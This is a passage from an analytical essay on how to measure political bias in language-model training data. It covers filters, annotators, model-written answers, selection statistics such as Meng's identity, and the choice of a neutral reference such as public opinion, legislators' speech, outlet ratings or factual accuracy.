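Other developers, including those of Olmo 3, still use a set of good examples, but much of it is chatbot text. Wettig and colleagues report that one leading filter's set is mostly conversations with GPT-4. An older model's style thus helps to define good writing for the next one. The Olmo 3 developers rank pages within each topic, so a politics page is compared only with other politics pages, but this does not balance left and right within the topic. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a different method, used for a Polish model, in which people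 labelled 2,520 documents by hand and the classifier learned from statistics about characters, words and sentences. This classifier should be less sensitive to political vocabulary, though it could still penalise a style that one side uses more.

None of these studies counts left-leaning and right-leaning documents before and after filtering. Ceron and colleagues come closest. They found that the left-to-right ratio was only slightly lower in the more heavily filtered material for Olmo 3's second round of training (1.66) than in the main corpus (1.77), and they conclude that filtering has only a limited effect on political content. The ratio was higher still, at 2.27, in RefinedWeb, which its developers cleaned with rules and a site blocklist. This is some evidence against the idea that corpora lean left because of quality classifiers. But the datasets also differ in their sources, and the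 main Olmo 3 corpus had already been through a quality filter, so one filter could have a large effect that these comparisons don't show.

For most commercial models, outsiders cannot attempt even this. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about their filters. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content" but does not explain what counts as harmful or low-quality.

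### Annotators and their instructions

Annotators write example answers, rank answers or label text for a classifier. Developers rarely publish anything about annotators' politics, but evidence on toxicity filters, which remove abusive text, suggests that a lean that comes from annotators need not be to the left. Gururangan and colleagues cite a study of Perspective, a widely used tool of this kind, which found that the tool's ratings matched the attitudes of conservative white annotators more closely than those of other groups. These annotators tended to rate African American English as more toxic.

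For post-training data, the best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Of the 19 who completed a survey, most were under 35 and had degrees, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The survey did not cover politics, and such a group would be hard to place on an American left-right scale anyway.

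The instructions may matter more than the annotators' own opinions. OpenAI asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and its definition of harm included damage to the environment and language that denigrates particular groups. Few people would object to these aims in general, but an annotator who applies them to two answers about immigration or gender may mark down the one with a blunt claim about a group. In many countries, that answer is more likely to come from the right. A conservative annotator who followed the instructions could make the same choice.

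Volunteers bring a different selection problem. Köpf and colleagues (2023) organised OpenAssistant, a public project in which volunteers wrote and ranked chatbot conversations. Of those who answered a survey, 89 per cent were men, and the median age was 26. According to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), OpenAssistant supplies 7,132 of the roughly 2.1 million example answers for Olmo 3, or about one in three hundred. Even if all the volunteers shared one outlook, they could account for only a small part of the lean in Olmo 3's dataset.

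### Answers written by other models

Language models now write much of what annotators used to write. A developer might, for example, collect a thousand questions about rent control and have an older model answer them. If the older model puts the case for tenants first in 700 of its answers, a new model trained to imitate all thousand will tend to do the same about 70 per cent of the time. No single answer has to be partisan for this to happen, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time might approve them all.

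In this way, the lean of an older model's pretraining corpus and annotators can reach a new model whose developer never saw either. This may partly explain why Ceron and colleagues found a stronger left skew in Olmo 3's post-training data than in its pretraining corpus. The requests may also contribute, since people who share their chatbot conversations may ask more about topics that concern the left. Comparing several models' answers to the same requests would separate the effect of the older model from that of the requests.

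Ranked answers pass on a political lean only through differences between the better and worse answer in each pair. If both lean left to the same degree, the pair gives the model no information about which lean is preferred. If a model judge regularly scores the more left-leaning answer higher, the new model moves left, even when people wrote all the answers. A reward model, which developers train to score answers, can have the same effect. Researchers have found a left lean even in reward models trained on truthful statements.

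For some pairs of answers, the Olmo 3 developers simply treated a large model's answer as better than a small model's. The new model therefore also learns any consistent political difference between those two models. Counting left-leaning and right-leaning answers in the whole dataset would miss this, so an auditor would have to compare the answer marked better with the one marked worse in each pair.

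## Why a dataset cannot reveal its own bias

Crawler rules and quality filters may each move a corpus to the left or the right, but developers who release a corpus rarely release the text they left out, so outsiders usually have only the documents that remain. Even if an auditor classified every one of those documents correctly, the count would give the corpus's exact lean but would not show whether any step in the selection had favoured one side.

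### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose that a developer selects a corpus from a source population, such as all the pages on the public web. The population contains *L* left-leaning and *R* right-leaning documents, and the developer keeps a share *a* of the left-leaning ones and a share *b* of the right-leaning ones. The corpus then has a left-to-right ratio of

(*a* × *L*) / (*b* × *R*) = (*L* / *R*) × (*a* / *b*).

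The ratio in the corpus equals the ratio in the source population multiplied by the retention ratio. An audit measures only the product. Both factors are unknown, and infinitely many pairs of values would give the same product.

Ceron and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.77 left-leaning documents to every right-leaning one in the main Olmo 3 corpus. A corpus of 1,770 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning documents has that ratio, and such a corpus could have come from very different populations.

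| Source population (left / right) | Share kept (left / right) | Retention ratio | Corpus (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 / 10,000 | 17.7% / 10% | 1.77 | 1,770 / 1,000 |
| 17,700 / 10,000 | 10% / 10% | 1.00 | 1,770 / 1,000 |
| 30,000 / 10,000 | 5.9% / 10% | 0.59 | 1,770 / 1,000 |

If the population was balanced, the selection made the corpus lean left. If the selection treated both sides alike, the lean came from the population. If the population had three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, the selection favored the right, even though the corpus still leans left. Reading the corpus more closely would not show which of these happened, because each could produce exactly the same corpus.

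The retention ratio also combines the effects of every step. Based on the reviewers' ratings of news outlets, crawler blocking alone would have a retention ratio of about 0.84. A quality filter with a ratio of 1.19 would cancel it almost exactly, so the overall selection would look neutral even though neither step was. If developers repeat favoured documents, the equation still holds, with *a* and *b* as the average number of copies of each document.

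### Why a larger corpus does not help

It is tempting to think that a corpus of several billion documents must come close to the mix of the web simply because it is so large. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why this is wrong. The identity in Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, holds for any dataset, however its makers collected it. Applied to the left-leaning share of political documents, it is

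share in corpus − share in population = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that the corpus includes. The standard deviation *σ* measures how mixed the population is, from 0 when every document is on the same side to 0.5 when the two sides are the same size. *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the corpus and being left-leaning. It is zero when the corpus includes the same share of each side's documents and positive when it includes a larger share of the left's.

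Suppose a population of documents is evenly split between left and right, and a corpus includes 1 per cent of it, with a correlation of 0.005 between leaning left and being included. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, so 52.5 per cent of the corpus leans left. A random sample of *n* documents has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*, which is also 2.5 points when *n* is 400. A corpus with millions of political documents would therefore estimate the left-leaning share of its source population about as accurately as 400 documents picked at random.

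A very small correlation can produce a large error. In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that the corpus includes 1.05 per cent of the left-leaning documents and 0.95 per cent of the right-leaning ones, a retention ratio of about 1.1. A correlation of only 0.028 would turn a balanced population into a corpus with the Olmo 3 ratio of 1.77. The error would then be 14 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of 13 documents.

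Crawling more of the web does not reduce the error if the retention ratio stays the same. Suppose the corpus grew until it held half of the population, with 52.5 per cent of the left-leaning documents and 47.5 per cent of the right-leaning ones. The square-root term would fall from 9.95 to 1, but the correlation would rise from 0.005 to 0.05, so the error would still be 2.5 points. The selection equation shows this more directly, because it does not contain *f*.

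A large dataset can be more misleading than a small one, because the usual margin of error shrinks as the dataset grows, whether or not the selection was fair. Meng guessed that all the polls before the 2016 American presidential election had together reached up to 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. The textbook margin of error for that many responses is 0.06 percentage points, but a correlation of just 0.005 between whether people responded and how they voted would make a realistic margin about 5 points.

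The figure of 0.005 comes from a large election survey in which Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to state their preference. Meng could calculate it only because the election had shown how people voted. The correlation can't be calculated from a corpus alone, because the calculation also needs information about the documents that were left out. Estimating it from the sample alone also faces a logical obstacle. If this were possible, an analyst could use the identity to calculate the sample's error, subtract it, and find the true mix of a population they knew nothing else about.

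*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with an outside figure, the official count of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round overestimated it by 14. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The identity is algebra, so no survey could refute it, but these three show how large the error can be even when professionals run the survey.

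Few surveys can be checked against an official count, as the vaccination surveys could. Bradley and colleagues suspected that the large surveys also had the wrong mix of Democrats and Republicans, but they could not check, partly because there is no undisputed figure for the partisan make-up of American adults. Counting the arguments on web pages is even harder than counting voters.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), designers of the Facebook survey, dispute part of this. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to follow trends and compare places, and a bias that stays constant cancels out of such comparisons. By early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed well with the official ranking (a rank correlation of 0.8). Bradley and colleagues also found that the rankings had improved by then, but they note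 that the survey's error had grown since January, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

Crawler blocking has changed which pages Common Crawl collects, so comparing its 2020 and 2025 snapshots cannot show how the web's political mix has changed.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the identity leaves out measurement error. Some people misreport whether they have had a vaccine, and a classifier mislabels some documents. The gap between a corpus and its population then reflects both selection and wrong labels, which adds a third unknown to the selection equation.

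### The stories that did not run

Researchers who study political slant in the news have long faced the same difficulty. They can count the stories a newspaper or broadcaster ran, but usually not those its editors considered and dropped. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes how the political scientist Tim Groeling got around the problem of this "unobserved population". American television networks commission their own presidential approval polls, so Groeling could compare the polls each network had with those it reported on its evening news between 1997 and 2008.

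CBS was 35 per cent less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise. For George W. Bush, it was 33 per cent more likely to report the drop. Fox News showed the opposite pattern in the most tightly controlled of Groeling's analyses. It was 67 per cent less likely to report a rise than a drop for Clinton, and 36 per cent more likely to report a rise than a drop for Bush. These figures work like retention ratios, with the full set of polls as the source population. They cover only stories about approval polls, not the networks' other political coverage.

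Party press releases provide another complete list of messages that outlets could have covered. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* used them to study a general election campaign and found that outlets favoured messages from the parties they leaned towards. The effect was strongest for the most newsworthy messages, so news judgement did not cancel out the bias.

Where no complete list of events exists, researchers can pool what every outlet covered. In *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda*, Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues did this for vaccine news from nearly all Italian outlets between 2016 and 2021. Outlets that fact-checkers rated as questionable favoured stories about harm or setbacks, while most of the reliable ones were close to balanced, with a slight preference for good news. Galeazzi and colleagues argue that such a wide range of outlets is unlikely to have missed much, but an event that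 every outlet ignored would not be in their pool. They describe their results as differences between outlets and do not try to measure all the events that occurred.

An auditor could pool several open corpora in the same way and see which had dropped more text from one side. The pool would be weaker than the Italian one because most open web corpora derive from Common Crawl. A page that Common Crawl never copied would be missing from all of those.

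Official records can sometimes help show what news coverage leaves out. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) cite research which found that how much news organisations cover crime is unrelated, or even inversely related, to official crime rates. No comparable record shows how many arguments people have made for and against rent control. Haider and colleagues have collected more than 140,000 articles from ten large publishers, but they still describe bias by omission as hard to detect, because the neglected issues are by definition those that get no attention.

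### Comparing text before and after a step

A developer who keeps the text from before and after a processing step can calculate that step's retention ratio without any outside reference, by dividing the left-to-right ratio after the step by the ratio before it. The population's ratio is a factor in both, so it cancels out.

Some classifier errors also cancel when counts from before and after filtering are compared. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 per cent of left-leaning documents but only 60 per cent of right-leaning ones. Given 1,000 of each, it would count 800 and 600, a ratio of 1.33 when the true ratio is 1. If a quality filter then keeps 50 per cent of the left-leaning documents and 40 per cent of the right-leaning ones, the classifier would count 400 and 240, a ratio of 1.67. Both ratios are wrong, but dividing 1.67 by 1.33 gives 1.25, the true ratio of the filter's two retention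 rates.

This works only if the classifier makes the same errors before and after the step. Neutral documents are the main danger because there are so many of them. For example, a collection might contain 30,000 left-leaning, 30,000 right-leaning and 940,000 neutral documents, and the classifier's only fault might be that it labels 1 per cent of the neutral ones as left-leaning. If a filter keeps half of the political documents on each side but only a tenth of the neutral ones, the measured ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents falls from 1.31 to 1.06. The filter then appears to have a retention ratio of 0.81, although it kept the same share of each side. An auditor could catch this by hand-labelling a sample of documents from before and after the filter.

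Dodge and colleagues compared removed and surviving documents in this way when they studied the word blocklist for C4. For each term that describes an identity, they calculated

log [ *P*(mentioned and removed) / (*P*(mentioned) × *P*(removed)) ],

where each *P* is a share of all documents. The result is zero if documents with the term are removed at the average rate and positive if they are removed more often. An auditor could put "left-leaning" and "right-leaning" in place of the identity terms. The difference between the two scores would be the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' removal rates.

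Comparing a step's output with its input shows only how that step changed the text. A filter with a retention ratio of 1 leaves any lean in its input unchanged. Developers can multiply the ratios of successive steps to cover everything from the crawled pages to the final mix, but they have no earlier text to compare the crawl with. No one has a record of what people might have written online but did not. Bradley and colleagues warn that bias at a single stage can greatly alter the result of a survey with several stages of selection. Neutral filters would therefore not show that the corpus as a whole was a fair selection.

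### Telling datasets apart

Auditors can also compare finished datasets with each other. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to identify which dataset a passage came from. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all derive from Common Crawl and went through similar cleaning, yet the model picked the right one 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. When it had to choose only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right 88 per cent of the time. Two machine-learning researchers who had looked through examples from both averaged 63 per cent.

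Much of the difference is in layout. After Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, the classifier's accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72 per cent. A simpler method that used only word frequencies still reached 63 per cent, so vocabulary differs as well. Subject matter also differs, and FineWeb-Edu contains far more science and education than the others. Models reproduce these differences after training. When models trained on three of the datasets generated new text, the classifier matched 89 per cent of the passages to the right dataset, almost the same share as for the original documents.

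In an early version of their paper, Mansour and Heckel called these differences "bias", as computer vision researchers do. They later changed the word to "fingerprints" so that readers would not confuse the differences with social biases. The new word also suits the political case, since a fingerprint distinguishes two datasets without showing that anything is wrong with either.

Suppose two datasets contain only political documents and are alike except that 60 per cent of one leans left and 60 per cent of the other leans right. The best possible classifier for telling them apart would assign every left-leaning document to the first dataset and every right-leaning one to the second, and would be correct 60 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would be the same whether the population was evenly split, matched one of the datasets, or leaned more strongly to one side than either.

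The score would also be easy to overlook, because if only 6 per cent of the documents were political, as in the Olmo 3 sample, accuracy would drop to 50.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. Mansour and Heckel describe a general form of this weakness, in which two datasets draw on the same sources in different proportions and the classifier misclassifies many passages. Line breaks alone can therefore produce a high score, while a large political difference may hardly affect it. A useful political test would have to use only political documents, with the formatting removed, and someone would have to read the passages that let the classifier identify each dataset.

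### Setting bounds

An analyst can narrow the range of possible answers by making an assumption about the selection. If neither side's documents were more than 1.5 times as likely to survive as the other's, the retention ratio lies between 0.67 and 1.5. A corpus with a left-to-right ratio of 1.77 must then have come from a population with a ratio between 1.18 and 2.66, which leaned left. If the analyst allows a factor of 2, the range is 0.89 to 3.54, and the population could have leaned either way.

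Conversely, someone who is confident that the population's ratio was at most 1.5 can conclude that the retention ratio was at least 1.18, and so that the selection favoured the left. This conclusion is only as reliable as the belief about the population. Someone who believes that the web leans left by two to one would conclude from the same corpus that the selection favoured the right.

Without any assumption about how the documents were selected, the bounds are nearly useless. In a corpus with a left-to-right ratio of 1.77, 64 per cent of the political documents lean left. If the corpus holds 1 per cent of the population's political documents, the other 99 per cent could all lean left or all lean right, so the population's left-leaning share could be anything from 0.6 to 99.6 per cent. The corpus would have to hold more than 78 per cent of the population's political documents to prove that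 most of them lean left. For the web, *f* itself has to be guessed because nobody knows the total number of political documents.

Meng suggests taking a plausible range for the correlation from a similar case in which the truth later became known. Pollsters, for example, can use the errors in one election's polls to judge how far off the next election's polls might be. No comparable event reveals the true political mix of web text. An auditor could take the range from a smaller collection with a complete list of its contents, but would have to assume that crawlers and filters treat the rest of the web's political text the same way.

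Developers who try to correct a political lean, for instance by repeating right-leaning documents, still have to decide when to stop. If they stop when the two sides are equal, they are using an even split as their reference. Balancing one trait may also leave others uncorrected. For example, the Census Bureau weighted its vaccine survey to match the adult population on education and race, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May 2021.

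Even a small random sample of the population would remove the need for most of these assumptions. If about 6 per cent of web pages are political, a random sample of 6,700 pages would contain about 400 political ones, enough to estimate the left-leaning share to within about 5 points. But such a sample is hard to draw. The small vaccine panel recruited its members from a list of postal addresses that covers nearly every American household. The web has no such list, and anyone compiling one would first have to decide which pages, languages and years to include.

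## What could serve as the reference

Even a perfect random sample of the web would settle whether a training dataset is politically biased only for people who accept the web as the reference. Comparing the same dataset with a different reference can lead to the opposite conclusion.

### One corpus, four comparisons

Ceron and colleagues classified 473,837 randomly chosen documents from the main Olmo 3 corpus, and labelled 18,196 as left-leaning and 10,260 as right-leaning. Of the documents that lean either way, 64 per cent lean left, with a sampling error of about half a percentage point.

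American adults are one possible reference. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reports that in surveys throughout 2025, 28 per cent of them called themselves liberal and 35 per cent conservative, a left share of 44 per cent among those who chose a side. In the same surveys, 47 per cent were Democrats or leaned that way and 42 per cent were Republicans or leaned that way, a left share of 53 per cent. Reddit's users, whose recommendations helped to define good text for GPT-3, are another possible reference. *Nearly Eight-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (Barthel, Stocking and colleagues, 2016) reports that 43 per cent of them were liberal and 19 per cent conservative, a left share of 69 per cent.

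| Reference | Left share | Olmo 3 corpus (64%) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 14 points to the left |
| American adults in 2025, by ideology | 44% | 20 points to the left |
| American adults in 2025, by party | 53% | 11 points to the left |
| Reddit users in 2016 | 69% | 5 points to the right |

The comparison with Reddit is the least reliable. Only about 180 of the 288 users surveyed chose a side, so the 69 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. With that margin, the corpus might match Reddit's users exactly.

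An even split is the easiest reference to use because it requires no measurements outside the corpus, and it gives neither side an advantage in numbers. The main objection is that it ignores how many people hold each view and how good the arguments are. A developer must also decide what to equalise. Removing 7,936 of the left-leaning documents in the Olmo 3 sample would make the document counts equal, but would also remove much of the text on affordable housing and minority rights, which appear mainly in left-leaning documents. In a country with four left-wing parties and two right-wing ones, equal space for each party would give the left two thirds of the text.

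The democratic argument for using public opinion as the reference is that it counts every adult once, including those who never write anything online. But the share of people who hold a view may not be the right share of text to give its arguments in a corpus. An unfamiliar minority view may need more text to explain than a popular one, and a popular belief can be false.

The choice of survey question also matters, as the gap between 44 and 53 per cent shows. Some people who call themselves conservative support a higher minimum wage, so a survey of ideology may not reflect opinion on particular issues. Surveys on particular questions, such as those about Supreme Court cases, avoid this problem but cover few subjects. Opinion also changes faster than a corpus does. According to Gallup, Republicans had a four-point lead in party preference in the last quarter of 2024, and Democrats had an eight-point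 lead a year later. A corpus that matched the first figure would have been biased to the right when measured against the second, even if no document had changed. An American survey is also an odd standard for a corpus that includes English text from Britain, India and Australia.

### What people write and what they read

The natural reference for finding out what a developer did to the text is everything on the web, because that is the source population in the selection equation. The web is less convincing as a standard of fairness, because most people write little about politics online, while a campaign or a government can publish as much as it can pay for.

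Barthel and colleagues counted Reddit comments about American presidential candidates in three months of 2015. Bernie Sanders appeared in about 165,000 of them, more than Hillary Clinton (85,000) and Donald Trump (73,000) combined. Sanders then lost the nomination to Clinton. A corpus that copied these discussions exactly would have represented the electorate poorly. The web also contains a growing amount of model-generated text, so a developer who used the web as the reference would partly be comparing a new corpus with the output of older models.

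Weighting each page by its number of readers would reduce the influence of pages that nobody visits. The mix of arguments in the corpus would then resemble what an average reader comes across. But people's reading depends partly on search engines, social networks and paywalls, and many people choose outlets they already agree with. A side whose supporters prefer radio and video would also count for less, because its arguments are not in writing.

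Measuring readership is difficult too. Traffic companies can estimate visits to a whole site more easily than visits to a single article, and this year's traffic is a poor guide to how widely people read the older pages in a corpus that covers twenty years. For news, a developer could start from the most popular outlets, such as the 94 most-visited American news outlets of 2019, whose articles Ceron and colleagues used to test their classifier. No similar list covers the forums, blogs and campaign sites that supply much of the web's political argument.

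### The speech of elected legislators

Legislators' speeches could serve as the reference because they are public and dated, and each speaker's party is known. Voters also elected the speakers, which gives the speeches some of the democratic appeal of a survey.

Economists have used legislators' speech to measure media bias since Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo published *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005). They counted how often members of Congress and news outlets cited various think tanks. An outlet whose citations resembled those of an average member counted as centrist, and most outlets fell to the left of that point. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro instead used phrases, such as "estate tax", which Democrats tended to use, and "death tax", which Republicans tended to use. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that a newspaper's language followed its readers'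 politics much more closely than its owner's identity, so legislators' speech and readers' preferences are less independent as references than they look.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied the phrase method to text from language models, and it would work equally well on a corpus. Rozado made a list of 1,000 two-word phrases for each party and compared how often they occurred in the text (*T*), in Democrats' speeches (*D*) and in Republicans' speeches (*R*). The score is

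JSD(*T*, *D*) − JSD(*T*, *R*),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of frequencies. For frequencies *p* and *q*, with *m* as their average, it is

½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*).

The score is zero when the two sets are identical. A negative score means the text is closer to Democrats' speech. All the chatbots Rozado tested scored below zero, and base models did too, but by a smaller margin.

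A score of zero means that a text is equally far from both parties. Rozado acknowledges that ordinary English may not score zero. Phrases that Democrats use more, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday language than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". A page that compares insurance plans would then score as closer to the Democrats even if it expressed no opinion. Correcting for this would require a reliable sample of everyday language, which is the reference that is missing.

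To check the method, Rozado scored a million articles from 48 news outlets and found a correlation of 0.80 with political ratings from the company AllSides. This is good evidence that the phrases can rank outlets from left to right, but it doesn't help locate the neutral point, because adding the same amount to every outlet's score would leave the correlation unchanged.

Another problem with Groseclose and Milyo's version is that the average member of Congress shifts whenever seats change hands, so an outlet can start to count as biased after an election even if its writing hasn't changed. For text from other countries, a researcher would need another legislature and another list of phrases.

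### Ratings of outlets and the people who make them

Professional reviewers, such as those at Media Bias/Fact Check, rate whole outlets. AllSides also asks people of different political views to judge articles without knowing where they appeared. Readers can notice loaded language or one-sided quotation that a list of phrases would miss, and ratings already exist for thousands of outlets. However, even with a perfect rating for every website, a developer would still have to decide how much text from each kind of outlet a corpus should contain.

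The ratings depend on who makes them. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports the classic experiment. In 1982 Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and people disagreed bitterly about how much responsibility Israel bore. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students (68 pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 with mixed or neutral feelings) the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre. The students then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour).

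| Students | Average rating | References to Israel judged favourable | Judged unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Israeli | 2.9 | 16% | 57% |
| Neutral or mixed | 3.8 | 19% | 54% |
| Pro-Arab | 6.7 | 42% | 26% |

Vallone and colleagues describe two causes. The first is that each side has its own view of what happened, so two people can agree on what a programme contained and still disagree about whether it was fair, because they judge it against different references. The second is that the students disagreed about the content itself. The pro-Arab students reported more favourable than unfavourable mentions of Israel, while the other groups found about three unfavourable mentions for every favourable one in the same footage.

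Choosing better-informed judges might not help, since partisans who felt they knew more about the events perceived more bias. Averaging ratings across a mixed panel cancels some of the disagreement, but the result depends on how much weight each group gets. The average across all 144 students is 3.9, which suggests coverage biased against Israel. Weighting the two partisan groups equally and leaving out the neutral students gives 4.8, which suggests almost fair coverage. Whoever assembles a panel therefore has to decide what share each side should have, which is what the panel was meant to determine.

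People do not always see news coverage as biased against their side. Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency to do so in pilot studies on coverage of the 1980 presidential election, which they ran after it was over. Few of those participants had strong feelings about the candidates. Human judgement of bias may therefore be sound on uncontroversial subjects and least dependable on the ones people argue about most.

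People who label single documents have similar difficulties. Two annotators for Ceron and colleagues read 200 documents from the Olmo 3 corpus and recorded each one's stance on eight policies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection. A classifier's results can hardly be more certain than the human labels used to test it.

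A party's name can also change a label. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2018), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer attached party names at random to statements about immigration and found that the names influenced how coders classified the statements. Hiding names removes this cue but may also remove information that a reader needs to understand an ambiguous sentence.

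### Truth against balance

Factual truth does not depend on any population's opinions, and developers generally want models to get facts right. If the evidence favours one side, an accurate corpus will not be evenly split. The evidence that human activity is warming the climate is overwhelming, so equal numbers of documents for and against would misrepresent the science. In the United States, doubt about human-caused warming is more common on the right. On other subjects, the evidence challenges views common on the left. When the University of Chicago polled leading economists in 2012, hardly any agreed that rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing.

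But accuracy can serve as the reference for only some political content. Economists can estimate how many flats a rent cap will take off the market. Whether protecting current tenants is worth that loss, however, depends on values, so evidence cannot determine the right ratio of documents for and against the cap. Rozado therefore recommends that AI systems be accurate about facts and neutral between lawful views about values. Applying that rule to a corpus would mean separating factual claims from value judgments, which many political articles combine in one paragraph.

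Even on a purely factual question, the true answer does not determine how many documents in a corpus should accept it and how many should deny it. A corpus with 900 documents that accept a well-supported finding and 100 that deny it mostly agrees with the evidence, and so does one with 990 and 10. Some text containing false claims is also useful, because a model has to learn what people believe before it can explain why they are mistaken.

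Accuracy and balance conflict most when one side's sources are less reliable. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on balance may have to include misinformation. Filtering for reliability could also make a corpus less balanced. Reward models trained on truthful statements lean left, which suggests that aiming only for truth may not produce a politically balanced result.

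Conservatives often object that the people who judge reliability lean left. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues addressed this objection in *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (2024), a study of news sharing on Twitter. Conservative users shared news from lower-quality sites on average than liberal users did, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people or Republicans alone rated the sites. This makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to liberal raters. The study covers sharing on only one platform, though, so someone would have to repeat the test on web pages to learn whether the result holds for a training corpus.

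### Whether neutrality is possible

Many references are defensible, and Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. A moderate position halfway between left and right is itself a political position. Declining to take part tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values that some people reject, such as tolerance. No one could verify that a system had achieved neutrality either, because the consequences of a decision are uncertain and outsiders cannot know a decision-maker's intentions.

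The philosopher John Rawls distinguished between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he argued that all three cannot hold at once and thought neutrality of effect was out of reach. For example, a developer can apply the same quality filter to every page, which is neutral in procedure, and not intend to help either side, which is neutral in aim. The filter may still keep more left-leaning pages than right-leaning ones, so its effect is not neutral. People who defend the filter because of its rules and people who criticise it because of its results may both be describing it correctly.

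Some datasets are still more biased than others. Fisher and colleagues follow another philosopher, Joseph Raz, in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and large asymmetries can be visible from many standpoints. In a sample of the example answers used to train Olmo 3, Ceron and colleagues labelled 3,289 items as left-leaning and 523 as right-leaning, a left share of 86 per cent. That is well to the left of an even split, the American public and Reddit's users in 2016. It is also to the left of the Reddit users who got news on the site, among whom the liberal share was 78 per cent. If the labels are roughly right, this dataset would count as balanced only against a reference further left than all of these. Whether the pretraining corpus counts as balanced, with a left share of 64 per cent, still depends on the reference.

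Some checks don't require choosing a mix. One approximation Fisher and colleagues propose is that a system should respond in nearly the same way when only background information changes. A developer could apply this to a quality filter by taking an article about a politician's housing plan, swapping the party names and comparing the scores. A consistent difference would be evidence of unequal treatment, regardless of the mix of views on the web or among the public. The test would miss a filter that responds to vocabulary or subject instead of names.

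Because a neutral dataset may be unattainable, Ceron and colleagues instead ask developers to document what a dataset contains, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it. Readers could then apply whichever reference they prefer. This would not settle the disagreement about fairness, but people would at least be arguing about the same numbers.

### How governments define neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies instructions for carrying it out. The principle of "truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of "ideological neutrality"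 requires them to be nonpartisan, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the models' outputs unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

The two principles correspond to truth and balance, and the order has no rule for when they conflict. In Rawls's terms, the ban on encoding judgements is about aim, because it applies only to what developers do intentionally. An unintended lean from crawled text would not seem to break it. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an example of an "ideological dogma", but Vought omits that example when restating the principle.

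The guidance doesn't specify a political mix for training data or a score that a model must reach. Vendors must supply a usage policy, resources for users, a way to report biased answers, and summary documents about the model, the system "and/or" the data, so a vendor may be able to comply without describing its data. Agencies can ask for more, including information about training and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, but Vought advises them to avoid demanding sensitive technical details where practicable.

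Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its version in May. On October 20 the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language and told them compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

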